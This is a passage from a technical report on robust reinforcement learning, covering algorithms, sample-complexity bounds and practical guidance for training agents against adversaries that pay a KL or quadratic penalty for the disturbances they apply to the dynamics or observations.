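Zhang and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called robust fitted-Z iteration, which learns from a fixed dataset of transitions collected under the nominal dynamics. Instead of the value of an action, it estimates the expected exponential

Z(s, a) = E[ exp(−V(s′)/λ) ].

The action's value is then Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − γλ log Z(s, a), and V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over all actions. The algorithm has four steps:

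1. Set Z to 1 for every state and action. Since log 1 = 0, each action's value starts out as its immediate reward.
2. For each recorded transition from (s, a) to s′, use the current Z to compute V(s′), and store exp(−V(s′)/λ) as the target.
3. Fit a new function Z, such as a neural network, that predicts the targets from s and a with the smallest mean squared error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then choose the action with the highest Q in each state.

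This works because the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the mean. In the lottery at λ = 5, the targets are 0.135 after a success and 1 after a failure. Their mean is 0.2218, which gives the exact value of 7.53. The targets in step 2 also include a logarithm, but it is taken of the fitted Z from the previous round, which already averages over many transitions.

To compute V(s′), the program has to compare every action available in s′, including actions that the dataset doesn't contain for that state. It therefore requires a known reward function. Zhang and colleagues say the method may suit small action sets better.

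The logarithm magnifies errors in Z when Z is small. If the fitted Z is too high by 0.001, the lottery's value falls by 0.02. For an action that leads to a certain 30, the true Z is exp(−6), or about 0.0025, and the same error lowers the value by 1.7. Squared error penalizes both errors equally, so the value estimates can be least accurate for the best actions.

Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss*, avoid this weakness by learning V directly with a different loss function. After each transition, the program makes the update

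V ← V − ηλ ( exp((V − y)/λ) − 1 ),

where y is the value observed after that one transition and η is the step size. In the lottery at λ = 5, if V is at its correct value of 7.53, a failure lowers it by 17.5η and a success raises it by 1.95η. Failures occur one time in ten, so the two changes cancel out on average.

The size of the update depends on the error V − y but not on the level of V, so the same error produces the same update in states worth 10 and 30. Large errors can still cause trouble, since a single update at λ = 5 lowers V by about 110,000η when V is 50 too high. The published version leaves out discounting. Matching the penalized Bellman equation requires setting y to r + γV(s′) and replacing λ with γλ in the update.

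### How much data a small penalty weight requires

For rewards between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the fitted-Z policy falls short of the best penalized value by at most

2γᵏ/(1−γ)² + 2γC/(1−γ)² × β⁻¹ exp(β/(1−γ)) × (sampling error + fitting error),

where k is the number of rounds and β = 1/λ. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for a dataset of N transitions. The fitting error measures how badly the chosen class of functions can represent the exact update. The constant C describes gaps in the data. It is the largest factor by which any policy, under moderately disturbed dynamics, could encounter a state and action more often than the dataset does.

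At γ = 0.99, the factor β⁻¹ exp(β/(1−γ)) is about 270 for β = 0.01 (λ = 100) and 220,000 for β = 0.1 (λ = 10). The amount of data required grows with the square of this factor, so lowering λ from 100 to 10 takes about 660,000 times as much data.

Zhang and colleagues didn't know whether the exponential was unavoidable or due to a flaw in their proof. Mortensen and Talebi proved that when a learner can query a simulator at any state and action, every algorithm needs, in the worst case, an amount of data that grows exponentially in β/(1−γ). Their own algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from counts and then runs value iteration, but their bound for it had twice the necessary exponent. Bahrami and colleagues removed the doubling with a sharper analysis of the same algorithm. At γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, this reduces the exponential factor from about 485 million to 22,000.

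Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi extended their result to fixed datasets, where the exponential is also unavoidable, in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026). Their lower bound grows with λ² (exp(x) + exp(−x) − 2), where x = 1/(λ(1−γ)). The table compares this bound with the fitted-Z guarantee at γ = 0.99. Both columns show the amount of data relative to the amount at λ = 100.

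| λ | Data for the fitted-Z guarantee | Lower bound for any method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 119 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 660,000 | 203 |

An example shows where the lower bound comes from. An action usually leads to a state worth 100 but occasionally to one worth 0, and λ = 10. Tilting multiplies the odds of the bad outcome by exp(10), or about 22,000. The action is worth 92.6 to the agent if the bad outcome's nominal probability is 1 in 20,000, and 95.6 if it is 1 in 40,000. The ordinary expected values differ by only 0.0025, so a risk-neutral learner could ignore the difference. A learner with a penalized adversary has to measure it, and may need tens of thousands of samples to see the bad outcome even once.

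Many environments are much easier than this, because a single step rarely makes the difference between the largest possible return and zero. If the values of the possible next states never differ by more than 10, the same argument gives a factor of exp(10/λ), which is only about 2.7 at λ = 10.

Zhang and colleagues also advise against a very large λ, because β⁻¹ exp(β/(1−γ)) starts to rise again once λ exceeds 1/(1−γ). That rise does seem to be a flaw in the proof, since the newer bounds for finite tables of states level off as λ grows.

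### Pessimism with a fixed dataset

An agent with a fixed dataset can't collect more data where it is unsure. If a risky action appears only five times in the data and happens to succeed each time, it looks safe, and an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value will pick it. Pessimistic methods correct for this by lowering each action's estimated value, and they lower it more where there are fewer relevant records.

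In the fixed-dataset work, Bahrami and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities from counts and run penalized value iteration with the deduction included. The data have to cover only the states and actions that the optimal policy visits, whereas fitted-Z iteration needs data on whatever any policy might encounter. But the amount of data the guarantee requires is inversely proportional to how often the optimal policy visits its rarest state, so one almost unreachable state can make the bound useless.

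The theoretical deduction is also too large for practical use. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 10, it stays at its maximum until the number of records of a given state and action reaches about 26,000 multiplied by a logarithmic factor. Until then, the program treats the action as if it had never appeared in that state.

Counting also becomes impractical when there are too many states to list. Tang and colleagues handle larger problems with R2PVI (robust regularized pessimistic value iteration), which uses their structured penalty on a mixture of d latent factors. Each episode has H steps, and the program works backwards from the last one. With a KL penalty, it does the following at each step:

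1. **Regression.** It fits exp(−V(s′)/λ) as a linear function of the mixture weights φ(s, a). The coefficient for each factor estimates the expected exponential under that factor.
2. **Clipping.** It raises any coefficient below exp(−H/λ) to that level. With rewards of at most 1, no state is worth more than H, so the true number can't be lower. Without this step, the regression could return a negative number, which has no logarithm.
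3. **Logarithm.** It multiplies the logarithm of each coefficient by −λ, which gives the value of each factor after the adversary has tilted it.
4. **Pessimism.** It averages these values with the weights φ(s, a), adds the reward and makes a deduction that is larger where the data contain few similar cases. The policy takes the action with the highest result.

In the wet-floor example at λ = 5, a large dataset would give coefficients of 0.135 for dry floors and 0.568 for wet ones. These correspond to values of 10 and 2.83, whose 80:20 average is 8.57. Averaging the coefficients before taking the logarithm would instead give 7.53, the value under an ordinary KL penalty.

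The guarantees for R2PVI also show that the exponential term is specific to the KL penalty. With KL, the bound on the policy's shortfall contains λ exp(H/λ). With chi-squared, the bound grows in proportion to 1 + 3H/(4λ), and with total variation it doesn't depend on λ except through the data coverage required. For H = 100 and λ = 10, ignoring logarithmic terms, the KL bound is more than 2,000 times the total variation bound, and the chi-squared bound is about four times the total variation bound. This is a reason to consider chi-squared or total variation when data are scarce, if the designer finds the changes their adversaries make plausible. Chi-squared requires more computation because the program has to search for a truncation level for each factor.

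### Exploring with bonuses

An agent that learns by acting can go and look for the data it lacks. He and colleagues therefore add a bonus where the pessimistic methods make a deduction. Before each episode, their algorithm ORBIT (online robust Bellman iteration) estimates the transition probabilities from all earlier episodes. It then works backwards through the H steps and computes

Q(s, a) = min{ robust estimate + bonus, largest possible remaining return }.

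The robust estimate is the reward plus the penalized value of the next state under the estimated probabilities. Q adds a bonus to this estimate, which is proportional to 1/√n after n visits to the state and action. Throughout the episode, the agent takes the action with the highest Q. If an action scores highly only because the agent has hardly tried it, trying it reduces its bonus.

ORBIT works with both penalties and budgets, so the two can be compared directly. He and colleagues measure its performance by regret, the total shortfall in robust value over K episodes relative to the best robust policy. The table gives the leading terms of their upper bounds on regret for S states and A actions. It omits logarithmic factors and a factor of √(CAK) that both bounds share, where C is a visitation ratio.

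| Divergence | Budget ε | Penalty weight λ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | S√S H² | S H² |
| KL | (1 + H√S/(ε p_min)) √S H | (1 + λ exp(H/λ) √S) √S H |
| Chi-squared | (1 + √ε) S√S H² | (1 + H/λ) S√S H² |

With total variation, the penalty improves the bound by a factor of √S. The budget formula contains a search over truncation levels, so the proof has to control the estimation error at every level at once. The penalty removes this search by fixing the level at V_min + λ.

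With KL, the budget bound depends on p_min, a positive number below every nonzero transition probability. If even one transition has a probability of one in a million, the term H/(ε p_min) is at least 200 million for H = 20 and ε = 0.1. The penalty doesn't require a positive lower bound on these probabilities. For the same H, its corresponding term, λ exp(H/λ), is 74 at λ = 10 but 44,000 at λ = 2, so the penalty is better only if λ is not too small compared with H.

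With chi-squared, the penalty bound is worse than the budget bound by a factor of up to about H, because the penalty formula subtracts a multiple of the variance while the budget formula subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. For values as large as H, the variance can be of order H², but the standard deviation only of order H.

The visitation ratio C is the largest ratio, over all policies, steps and states, between the probability of reaching a state under the worst-case dynamics and the probability under the nominal ones. In the lottery at λ = 5, the adversary raises the probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.451, so the failure state has a ratio of 4.5. If the agent reaches some state only after three such failures in a row, and the adversary raises the probability of each in the same way, the ratio for that state is 92. The agent would practise in that state in one training episode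 in 1,000, but would reach it in about one episode in 11 under the worst-case dynamics.

He and colleagues prove that some problems force every learner to incur regret of at least order √(CK), for all three divergences and for both penalties and budgets. For budgets, they also construct problems in which C = 4^A, where A is the number of actions. With 10 actions, C is more than a million and the regret is of order 1,000√K. Exploration bonuses can't fix this, because the agent almost never reaches the state where it needs practice in the training environment.

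Earlier online methods avoided the difficulty by combining a total variation budget with fail states that the agent can't leave. The adversary then shifts probability only towards fail states, so no other state becomes more likely than it was in training. The agent has nothing to learn in a fail state because its choice of action makes no difference there. This argument doesn't hold for KL and chi-squared divergences, because the adversary also makes some ordinary states more likely.

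### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, adjust the parameters of a policy directly in the direction that raises its return. For the penalized problem, Zhang and colleagues prove that this direction is

∇V(s₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ],

where Q is the penalized value of the action under the current policy. The formula looks the same as the one for ordinary reinforcement learning. It contains no term for the adversary's reaction to a change in the policy, because the adversary is already at its minimum, where a small adjustment has no first-order effect. The difference is in the expectation, which runs over trajectories from the tilted dynamics instead of the nominal ones.

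In a small problem with a known model, a program can calculate the tilted dynamics and the exact gradient, so Zhang and colleagues' guarantee of reaching the global optimum applies. The number of steps the guarantee requires grows with M⁴, where 1/M is a lower bound on how often any policy visits any state under its worst-case dynamics. The same proof gives M² for an ordinary MDP, so if M is 100, the robust problem requires 10,000 times as many steps. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the extra factor of M² is necessary.

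A learner usually has trajectories only from the nominal dynamics. In principle, it can correct for this by weighting each transition by the ratio of its tilted probability to its nominal one. In the lottery at λ = 5, the weight is 4.51 for a failure and 0.61 for a success. These weights multiply over a trajectory, so after 20 such lotteries in a row, a few trajectories with many failures dominate the average. About 31 million nominal trajectories then provide as much information as one from the tilted dynamics.

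A simulator that can draw several next states from the same point makes this easier. The program can draw ten candidates, pick one with probability proportional to exp(−V(s′)/λ) and continue from there. But in the lottery, this produces a failure 35% of the time instead of the correct 45%, because about a third of the batches contain no failures. More candidates reduce the error but require more simulator calls at every step. The alternative is to train an adversary that generates the disturbed transitions itself.

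## Training an explicit adversary that pays for its disturbances

An explicit adversary is a second policy, usually a neural network, that observes the state and outputs a disturbance, such as a force on a robot's torso. It earns reward when the agent does badly, minus a penalty for the size of the disturbance. The program no longer has to reweight nominal trajectories, but the adversary has to learn which disturbances to apply, and training it alongside the agent can destabilize both.

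### The penalty for a push

Suppose the simulator adds normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance σ² to the next state, and the adversary shifts the mean to w. At a noise value z, the log ratio of the two densities is (2wz − w²)/(2σ²). Under the adversary's distribution, z averages w, so

KL = w²/(2σ²).

The KL penalty on the push w is therefore cw², where c = λ/(2σ²). For several noise sources with covariance matrix Σ, the penalty is (λ/2) wᵀΣ⁻¹w, so a push of a given size is penalized most in directions where the simulator has little noise.

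H-infinity control uses the same quadratic penalty to keep a system's errors small relative to the disturbances that cause them. The gain is the largest possible ratio of total error to total disturbance, each measured as the square root of a sum of squares. A controller keeps the gain at or below g if, starting from rest, no disturbance w can make the sum of (error² − g²w²) positive. This is a game in which the adversary tries to maximize the squared error minus a penalty of g²w², so g² plays the role of c.

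*Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya, 2005) brought this game into reinforcement learning. Their earlier conference paper with the same title explains how the penalty relates to model error. If the gain from disturbance to error is at most g, the system remains stable under any stable model error whose own gain, from error back to disturbance, is below 1/g. With σ = 1, for example, λ = 8 corresponds to g = 2, so the system tolerates stable model errors with a gain below one half.

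Their program has an actor that controls the system, a disturber that pushes it and a critic that estimates the value of each state. They tested the program on swinging up a pendulum and holding it upright, training with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. The robust controller still succeeded with 3 kg and a coefficient of 0.3, while the standard one failed. But the standard controller needed fewer swings with the original pendulum.

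Researchers still use this formulation. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) trains a controller and an adversary in an H-infinity game and applies the method to quadrotors. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* uses the equivalence with risk sensitivity to solve the game with the adversary instead of optimizing exponential utility, whose nonlinearity makes it awkward for policy gradients. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) gives the adversary a budget that limits its average power, but starts by solving a penalized version of the problem.

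### A scalar example and the breakdown point

Take a cost of x², where x has a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and let λ = 4. The nominal expected cost is 1² + 1 = 2. An adversary that can only shift the mean maximizes the expected cost minus the penalty:

(1 + w)² + 1 − 2w².

The maximum is at w = 1, where the expected cost is 5, the penalty is 2 and the penalized cost is 3.

An adversary that can change the whole distribution reaches λ log E[exp(x²/λ)] = 3.39, which is the entropic risk value with its signs reversed for costs. The tilted distribution has mean 2 and variance 2, so the adversary makes the same shift as before but also doubles the variance. A network that outputs only a push leaves out the increase in variance. With a quadratic cost, this omission doesn't affect the best push, but it makes the policy look slightly more robust than it is.

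| λ | Shift w | Expected cost after the shift | Penalized cost, shift only | Penalized cost, any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 2.56 | 2.25 | 2.37 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3.39 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 4.65 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 26 | 6 | 7.01 |
| 2.1 | 20 | 442 | 22 | 24.20 |
| 2 | no limit | no limit | infinite | infinite |

At λ = 2, the penalty is w², which cancels the quadratic part of the cost and leaves 2 + 2w, which the adversary can make arbitrarily large by increasing w. The breakdown point, at or below which the adversary can drive the penalized cost to infinity, is therefore 2. Just above it, small changes in λ have large effects. Lowering λ from 2.5 to 2.1 raises the expected cost under attack from 26 to 442.

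The lottery has no breakdown point because its payoffs are bounded. With normal noise, a cost that grows like |x| also has no breakdown point, but if the cost grows like x⁴, an adversary with this penalty can increase its objective without limit, however large λ is. A hard cap on the force keeps the objective finite, but when λ is below the breakdown point, the adversary pushes as hard as the cap allows.

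The breakdown point also depends on the policy, because a push can have lasting effects. Suppose x keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next and the adversary adds w at each step. A steady push of 1 eventually holds x at 10, which gives a loss of 100 per step, so without discounting the penalty coefficient c has to exceed 100. With unit noise variance, the breakdown point is λ = 200. A controller that cuts the 90% to 50% reduces the steady value of x to 2 and the breakdown point to 8. A λ between 8 and 200 is therefore large enough for this controller but too small for one that leaves the figure at 90%.

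### The alternating loop

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, popularized the standard training procedure, in which the agent and the adversary take turns to learn. They limited the adversary's force with a cap. With a penalty, the loop runs as follows:

1. The program trains the agent without an adversary and logs its nominal return.
2. It freezes the agent and runs episodes in which the adversary adds a push w at every step. The adversary's reward is −r − γλw²/(2σ²). After each batch of episodes, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the adversary. The program logs the average and largest push in physical units, the total penalty per episode and the agent's return under attack.
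3. It freezes the adversary and updates the agent on new episodes, with r + γλw²/(2σ²) as the agent's reward. It logs r and the penalty separately.
4. It runs the updated agent without an adversary, logs the new nominal return and goes back to step 2.
5. At the end, it freezes the agent for good and trains a new adversary from scratch. The log records the push, the penalty and the return under this attack.

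The agent's reward in step 3 includes the penalty because the penalized robust problem includes it. Leaving it out would make the agent more cautious. At λ = 5, for example, the agent would value the lottery at 5.49 instead of 7.53.

The logs can also reveal an undertrained adversary. The damage is the nominal return minus the return under attack, both measured with the same frozen agent. If the penalty exceeds the damage, the adversary would score higher by doing nothing, so it needs more training. In the scalar example at λ = 4, the damage of 3 exceeds the penalty of 2. A push that grows from round to round while the nominal return falls suggests that λ is below the current policy's breakdown point.

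Step 5 is necessary because the adversary from the loop has learned to disturb only the agents it trained against. Pinto and colleagues tested their policies this way, and those trained with an adversary did better than the baseline. Averaged over 50 training runs, the adversarially trained policies also earned more reward than the baseline on four simulated robots without disturbances. Later work found this benefit less reliable.

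### An adversary that repeats one attack

If the adversary always makes the same attack, the agent can learn to counter only that attack. Pinto and colleagues therefore kept retraining the adversary, but retraining doesn't always prevent the problem. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) trained a simulated car to keep or change lanes while an adversary disturbed its steering and acceleration. The strongest disturbance was almost always the most harmful, so the adversary settled on it, and the car's policy generalized poorly to other disturbances.

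A quadratic penalty removes the adversary's incentive to push at full strength everywhere. If each unit of push lowers the agent's value by v, the best push is σ²v/λ. At λ = 4 with unit variance, this is 2 where v is 8, such as near a ledge, and 0.1 where v is 0.4. The agent therefore trains against disturbances of different sizes. But the direction of the push in each state is still predictable, so the agent can learn to counteract it.

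Ma and colleagues used a simpler incentive. At every step, their adversary received a bonus of 3 for each disturbance that stayed below its limit, which was 20% of the car's maximum steering or acceleration. A disturbance at 99% of the limit still received the full bonus, so the adversary lost reward only for reaching the limit, not in proportion to the disturbance's size. This probably works because the adversary draws its disturbances from a normal distribution and has to center them well below the limit to avoid reaching it.

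They combined this bonus with fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour. The resulting policy had no collisions, even when a new adversary trained against it. They also tested the policies on cars with slower steering or different axle positions. On these cars, most of the adversarially trained policies earned less reward and collided more often than the policy from ordinary training. The policy trained with both the bonus and self-play was safer and lost only a little reward, but neither method was enough alone. Averaging over past attacks seems to address the predictability that remains after the adversary has learned to use its disturbances sparingly.

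### Cycling

The two learners can keep adjusting to each other's changes. Suppose the agent in the scalar example chooses the mean m of x. The adversary's best shift is then w = 2m/(λ − 2), and the agent's best reply to a fixed shift is m = −w. The solution of the game is m = 0 and w = 0.

With λ = 4 and m = 1, the adversary shifts by 1. The agent replies with m = −1, the adversary reverses its shift, the agent returns to m = 1, and the cycle repeats forever. At λ = 10, each reply is a quarter the size of the one before, so the players converge. At λ = 3, each reply is twice the size of the one before, so they diverge. A penalty can therefore stop the cycling, but in this game λ must be above 4, which is twice the breakdown point of 2.

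Smaller steps for the agent also help. If it moves only a fraction η of the way to its best reply, each round multiplies m by 1 − ηλ/(λ − 2). With λ = 4 and η = 0.25, m halves every round. The agent has to learn more slowly as λ gets closer to the breakdown point. At λ = 2.1, η has to be below about 0.095 for m to shrink.

### Collapse in linear-quadratic systems

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied the alternating loop in linear systems with quadratic costs. Their adversary already pays a quadratic price, so their failures show what a penalty alone cannot prevent. One of their examples is the system

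x′ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w,

where u is the control and x′ is the next state. The agent minimizes the sum of x² + u² − 2.07w², and the adversary maximizes it. With no control, the state grows 2.7-fold at every step. At the solution of the game, u is about 5.50x and w is about −0.88x.

Suppose training begins with the controller u = 4.6x. Without an adversary, the state shrinks to 63% of its size at every step. But the stability condition of Zhang, Hu and Başar implies that this controller needs a penalty coefficient above 3.64, and the coefficient here is only 2.07. When the adversary trains against this controller, the adversary's gains are unlimited and the system becomes unstable. The controller at the solution only needs a coefficient above about 1.17.

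Starting with u = 6.6x avoids this problem, because the minimum penalty coefficient for that controller is 1.88, below the 2.07 used here. The adversary settles on w = 2.56x. When the agent then trains against this fixed rule, the system still becomes unstable. The adversary's penalty at each step is 2.07 × 2.56² x², or 13.6x², which the agent's objective counts as a gain, so the agent benefits from keeping the state large. When it reduces its control from 6.6x to 3x, its total cost falls from 54 to −54 times the square of the initial state. As the control approaches 2.92x, the state stops shrinking and the cost goes to minus infinity.

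This exploit works only because the adversary is frozen. An adversary that could respond would stop making such heavily penalized disturbances. Zhang, Hu and Başar therefore retrain the adversary to convergence after every small update of the agent. They prove this reaches the solution if the initial controller can withstand its worst-case disturbance and the steps are small enough. In experiments, updating both players once per round also worked from such a controller, although some schedules with several adversary updates failed.

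To find a suitable start, they first adjust the controller until its gain from disturbance to error is low enough. That gain is hard to measure when the controller is a neural network running a walking robot, so a designer can instead begin with a large λ and lower it as the policy improves. In *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove that policy-gradient methods that need only sampled trajectories converge globally on linear problems.

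### Collapse when the agent is still weak

Collapse can also happen with bounded rewards. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out that in systems that are hard to stabilize, learning a powerful attack is easier than learning a stable policy. An adversary that is too strong then biases the agent's experience and can even make the final policy less robust. Ma and colleagues saw agents that never recovered from failures early in training.

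They argue that penalizing strong disturbances counteracts this. A weak agent fails whatever the adversary does, so strong and weak disturbances do similar damage, and the penalty makes weak ones the better choice for the adversary. As the agent improves, weak disturbances stop working and stronger ones become worth the penalty. The adversary's strength therefore increases with the agent's skill, without a schedule.

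The argument is less convincing when success is rare. Suppose an untrained agent earns the reward of 10 in only 10% of attempts and nothing otherwise. At λ = 5, the adversary lowers its chance of success to 1.5%, with a divergence of only 0.06. The loss in expected value is small, but the agent now sees about one seventh as many successes to learn from. The penalty doesn't protect the rare successes an early learner needs, so there is good reason to train the agent without an adversary first.

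### Entropy-regularized adversaries

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, by Reddi and colleagues, gives the adversary the same kind of entropy bonus that soft actor-critic gives the agent. The bonus acts as a KL penalty for departing from uniformly random forces within a permitted range. Its weight corresponds to λ, and the adversary's best response tilts the uniform distribution exponentially towards harmful forces.

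The baseline for this penalty is therefore random forces rather than the undisturbed simulator. Even with a very large λ, the agent trains under random forces, and the method still needs a cap to define their permitted range.

Their algorithm, QARL, starts with a nearly random adversary and gradually lowers λ almost to zero, but only while the agent's return stays above a threshold. The final adversary can therefore use any force up to the cap, so the penalty is a training aid and not part of the final objective.

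Reddi and colleagues compared several methods with soft actor-critic, which has no adversary, on 15 simulated control tasks. They measured performance as the return against a new adversary trained on the finished policy, and robustness as the return with no adversary but under changed conditions, such as different masses and friction.

| Method | Change in performance | Change in robustness |
|---|---|---|
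| Capped adversary, no schedule | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Gradually rising force cap | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The method with a rising force cap used a similar automatic schedule, so gradual training alone does not explain QARL's advantage. Randomness probably helps because an adversary that varies its attacks is harder to overfit to. In a maze with sideways wind, a four-legged robot trained with QARL learned to anchor one leg to the ground and walk with the others. It could withstand winds four times as strong as those in training.

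### Adversaries that alter observations

A related group of methods penalizes an adversary that changes what the agent sees. The true state evolves normally, but the agent acts on a false reading. In *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024) assume a distribution of sensor noise and penalize the adversary for its KL divergence from that distribution. At each step, their program draws 64 noisy readings, estimates how well the agent would do after each one, and picks one at random, with exponentially greater weight on the harmful ones.

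This adversary needs no training or extra episodes because the agent's existing value estimates can predict the damage from a misleading reading. The true state is known, and the reading changes only the agent's action. With an adversary that alters the dynamics, the program also has to find out which state a disturbance would lead to.

Under attacks with λ from 4 to 2,048, the policies, trained at λ = 4, matched or outperformed a method that makes the policy less sensitive to small changes in its input. On the Hopper robot, they did worse at λ of 1 or less, where the attacks were stronger than in training. Drawing one reading instead of 64 leaves the adversary no choice, and this gave higher returns without attacks but less robustness.

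In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) trained a network to imitate the tilted distribution directly. They compared this method with soft actor-critic, the smoothness method and a version that alternates between training the agent and training a separate adversary. The table lists each policy's lowest average return across a range of attacks.

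| Robot | No defence | Smoothness | Alternating training | KL-penalized adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −51 | 2,026 | 1,823 | 3,584 |
| Hopper | 2,979 | 2,947 | 3,198 | 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 5,180 | 1,343 | 4,981 |
| Ant | −1,953 | 68 | −354 | 2,757 |

Alternating training used 4 to 11 times as many simulator steps as the KL-penalized method and did better only on Hopper. Several of the adversarial versions also included the smoothness term, which partly confounds the comparison. Gaining robustness on HalfCheetah reduced the return without attacks from 10,985 to 5,881. On Ant, training only on falsified readings made the agent so pessimistic that learning failed, and mixing them equally with true readings fixed this.

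### Attacks that leave the task possible

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, limit the adversary by how much return the agent can still achieve. They measure the gap between the best possible return without attacks and the best possible under the worst permitted attack. A policy that has adapted to the adversary's attack must still be able to recover a fixed share of this gap.

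In the lottery, the gap runs from 0 to 9 if the adversary may make failure certain. With a share of 60%, the adversary has to leave an expected value of 5.4, so it can raise the failure probability to at most 0.46. The limit is the same if the lottery pays 1 instead of 10. A penalized adversary, by contrast, would concentrate on the larger lottery.

The difference between a penalized adversary and a reward-preserving one matters most when a danger is unavoidable. Suppose a robot has to cross a narrow bridge to reach its goal. A penalized adversary pushes hardest on the bridge, where a push does the most damage, and may make crossing impossible. A reward-preserving adversary has to push more gently there, but it can push much harder if a safe detour exists, since the agent can still get most of its return by going around.

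However, this limit can remove the incentive to be careful. Schott and colleagues show that if the worst permitted attack can destroy all reward everywhere, the agent's best policy under the limited attack is the same as with no adversary. Every option loses the same proportion of its value, so the ranking doesn't change. The lottery would be worth 5.4 and a certain 8 would be worth 4.8, so the agent would choose the lottery. The range of permitted attacks has to be narrow enough that safe options lose a smaller share of their value than risky ones.

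The program trains a critic to predict the return after an attack of any given strength, then uses the critic to find the strongest attack that preserves the required share. Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah with falsified observations and three training runs per setting. Policies trained at one fixed attack strength did well only near that strength. Training with random strengths gave broader protection, but preserving 60% of the gap gave higher returns at every strength they tested, including zero. They left attacks on the dynamics for future work.

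## Setting the penalty weight

Lowering the penalty weight λ strengthens the adversary and makes the agent more cautious. For example, in the choice between the lottery and a certain 8, the agent switches to the certain 8 once λ falls below about 6.6.

If the nominal model is right, switching lowers the average return from the lottery's 9 to 8. Switching raises the average return only if the true failure probability exceeds 0.2, because the lottery then averages less than 8. The gain is 1 at a failure probability of 0.3 and 2.5 at 0.45. A designer who thinks the probability is either 0.1 or 0.45 should therefore want the switch only if they give 0.45 more than a 29% chance.

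The failure probability the adversary chooses is a poor guide to when the agent will switch. At λ = 12.3 the adversary raises this probability to 0.2, but the agent still values the lottery at 8.55 because the penalty counts towards its value. The agent becomes indifferent only at λ = 6.6, where the adversary raises the failure probability to 0.34. If a designer sets λ so that the adversary produces the failure probability they fear, the agent will be less cautious than if it simply assumed that probability.

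### Reward scale and horizon

If all rewards are multiplied by ten, λ must also be multiplied by ten to keep the adversary equally strong. Automatic reward scaling can therefore change the adversary's strength during training. Many PPO implementations divide rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of returns. If this estimate rises from 2 to 50 as a robot learns to walk, a weight of 1 in the code corresponds to λ = 2 in the original units at the start and λ = 50 at the end. This unintentionally weakens the adversary as the agent improves. Dividing λ by the same running estimate prevents this.

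With a longer horizon, the adversary also does more damage at the same λ. For example, suppose a machine earns 1 per step and breaks down permanently with probability 0.01 after each step. At λ = 5 and γ = 0.9, the adversary raises the breakdown probability to 0.05, and the machine is worth 8.2 instead of its nominal 9.2. At γ = 0.99, the same λ gives a breakdown probability of 0.17 and a value of 14.9 instead of 50.3, because a breakdown now destroys much more future income. Raising λ to about 17 brings the breakdown probability back down to 0.05.

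Economists have a formula for this adjustment. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture on asset prices, considers an agent whose utility is the logarithm of consumption. In this report's symbols, a penalty weight of λ gives the same choices as a relative risk aversion of R when

λ = 1 / ((1−γ)(R−1)).

Doubling the horizon 1/(1−γ) with R fixed therefore doubles λ. The effect of a budget ε also depends on the horizon. For rewards between 0 and 1, Kim and Sreenath bound the gap between nominal and robust value by γ√(2ε)/(1−γ)². With ε fixed, this bound grows 110-fold when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

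A convenient unit for λ is s, the typical standard deviation of the next state's value. When λ is large, the adversary's divergence per step is about s²/(2λ²), so λ = 5s gives roughly 0.02, whatever the units of reward.

### Comparing the adversary with known errors

An engineer who has measured some of the simulator's errors can look for a λ that produces disturbances of about the same size:

1. Train a policy at a trial λ.
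2. At the states that the policy visits, tilt the nominal probabilities and record both the divergence and the physical change, such as the push in newtons.
3. Express the measured errors in the same terms.
4. Multiply λ by the square root of the ratio of the adversary's divergence to the measured one. For pushes, use the plain ratio of their sizes.
5. Retrain and repeat, because the new policy has a different value function.

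Suppose engineers have measured the lottery's failure rate on several machines, and the worst one fails 16% of the time. Its divergence from the nominal model is 0.017. With a trial weight of λ = 10, the adversary's divergence is 0.073, so the rule in step 4 raises λ to about 20.6. Applying the rule again gives λ = 18.3, close to the exact answer of 18.6.

The penalty is for variation that a single correction to the nominal model can't remove. If every machine failed 16% of the time, the engineers should correct the model instead. Even at λ = 18.6, the agent values the lottery at about 8.7 and takes it over the certain 8, which is the right choice at that failure rate.

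The average divergence can hide extreme disturbances. If the adversary reaches a divergence of 0.41 at one state in a hundred and does nothing elsewhere, the average is only 0.004, so the log should also include the largest values. When the designer added the simulator's noise artificially, measuring disturbances in physical units is safer than using divergence, because the divergence of a push depends on the noise level.

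### Detection-error probabilities

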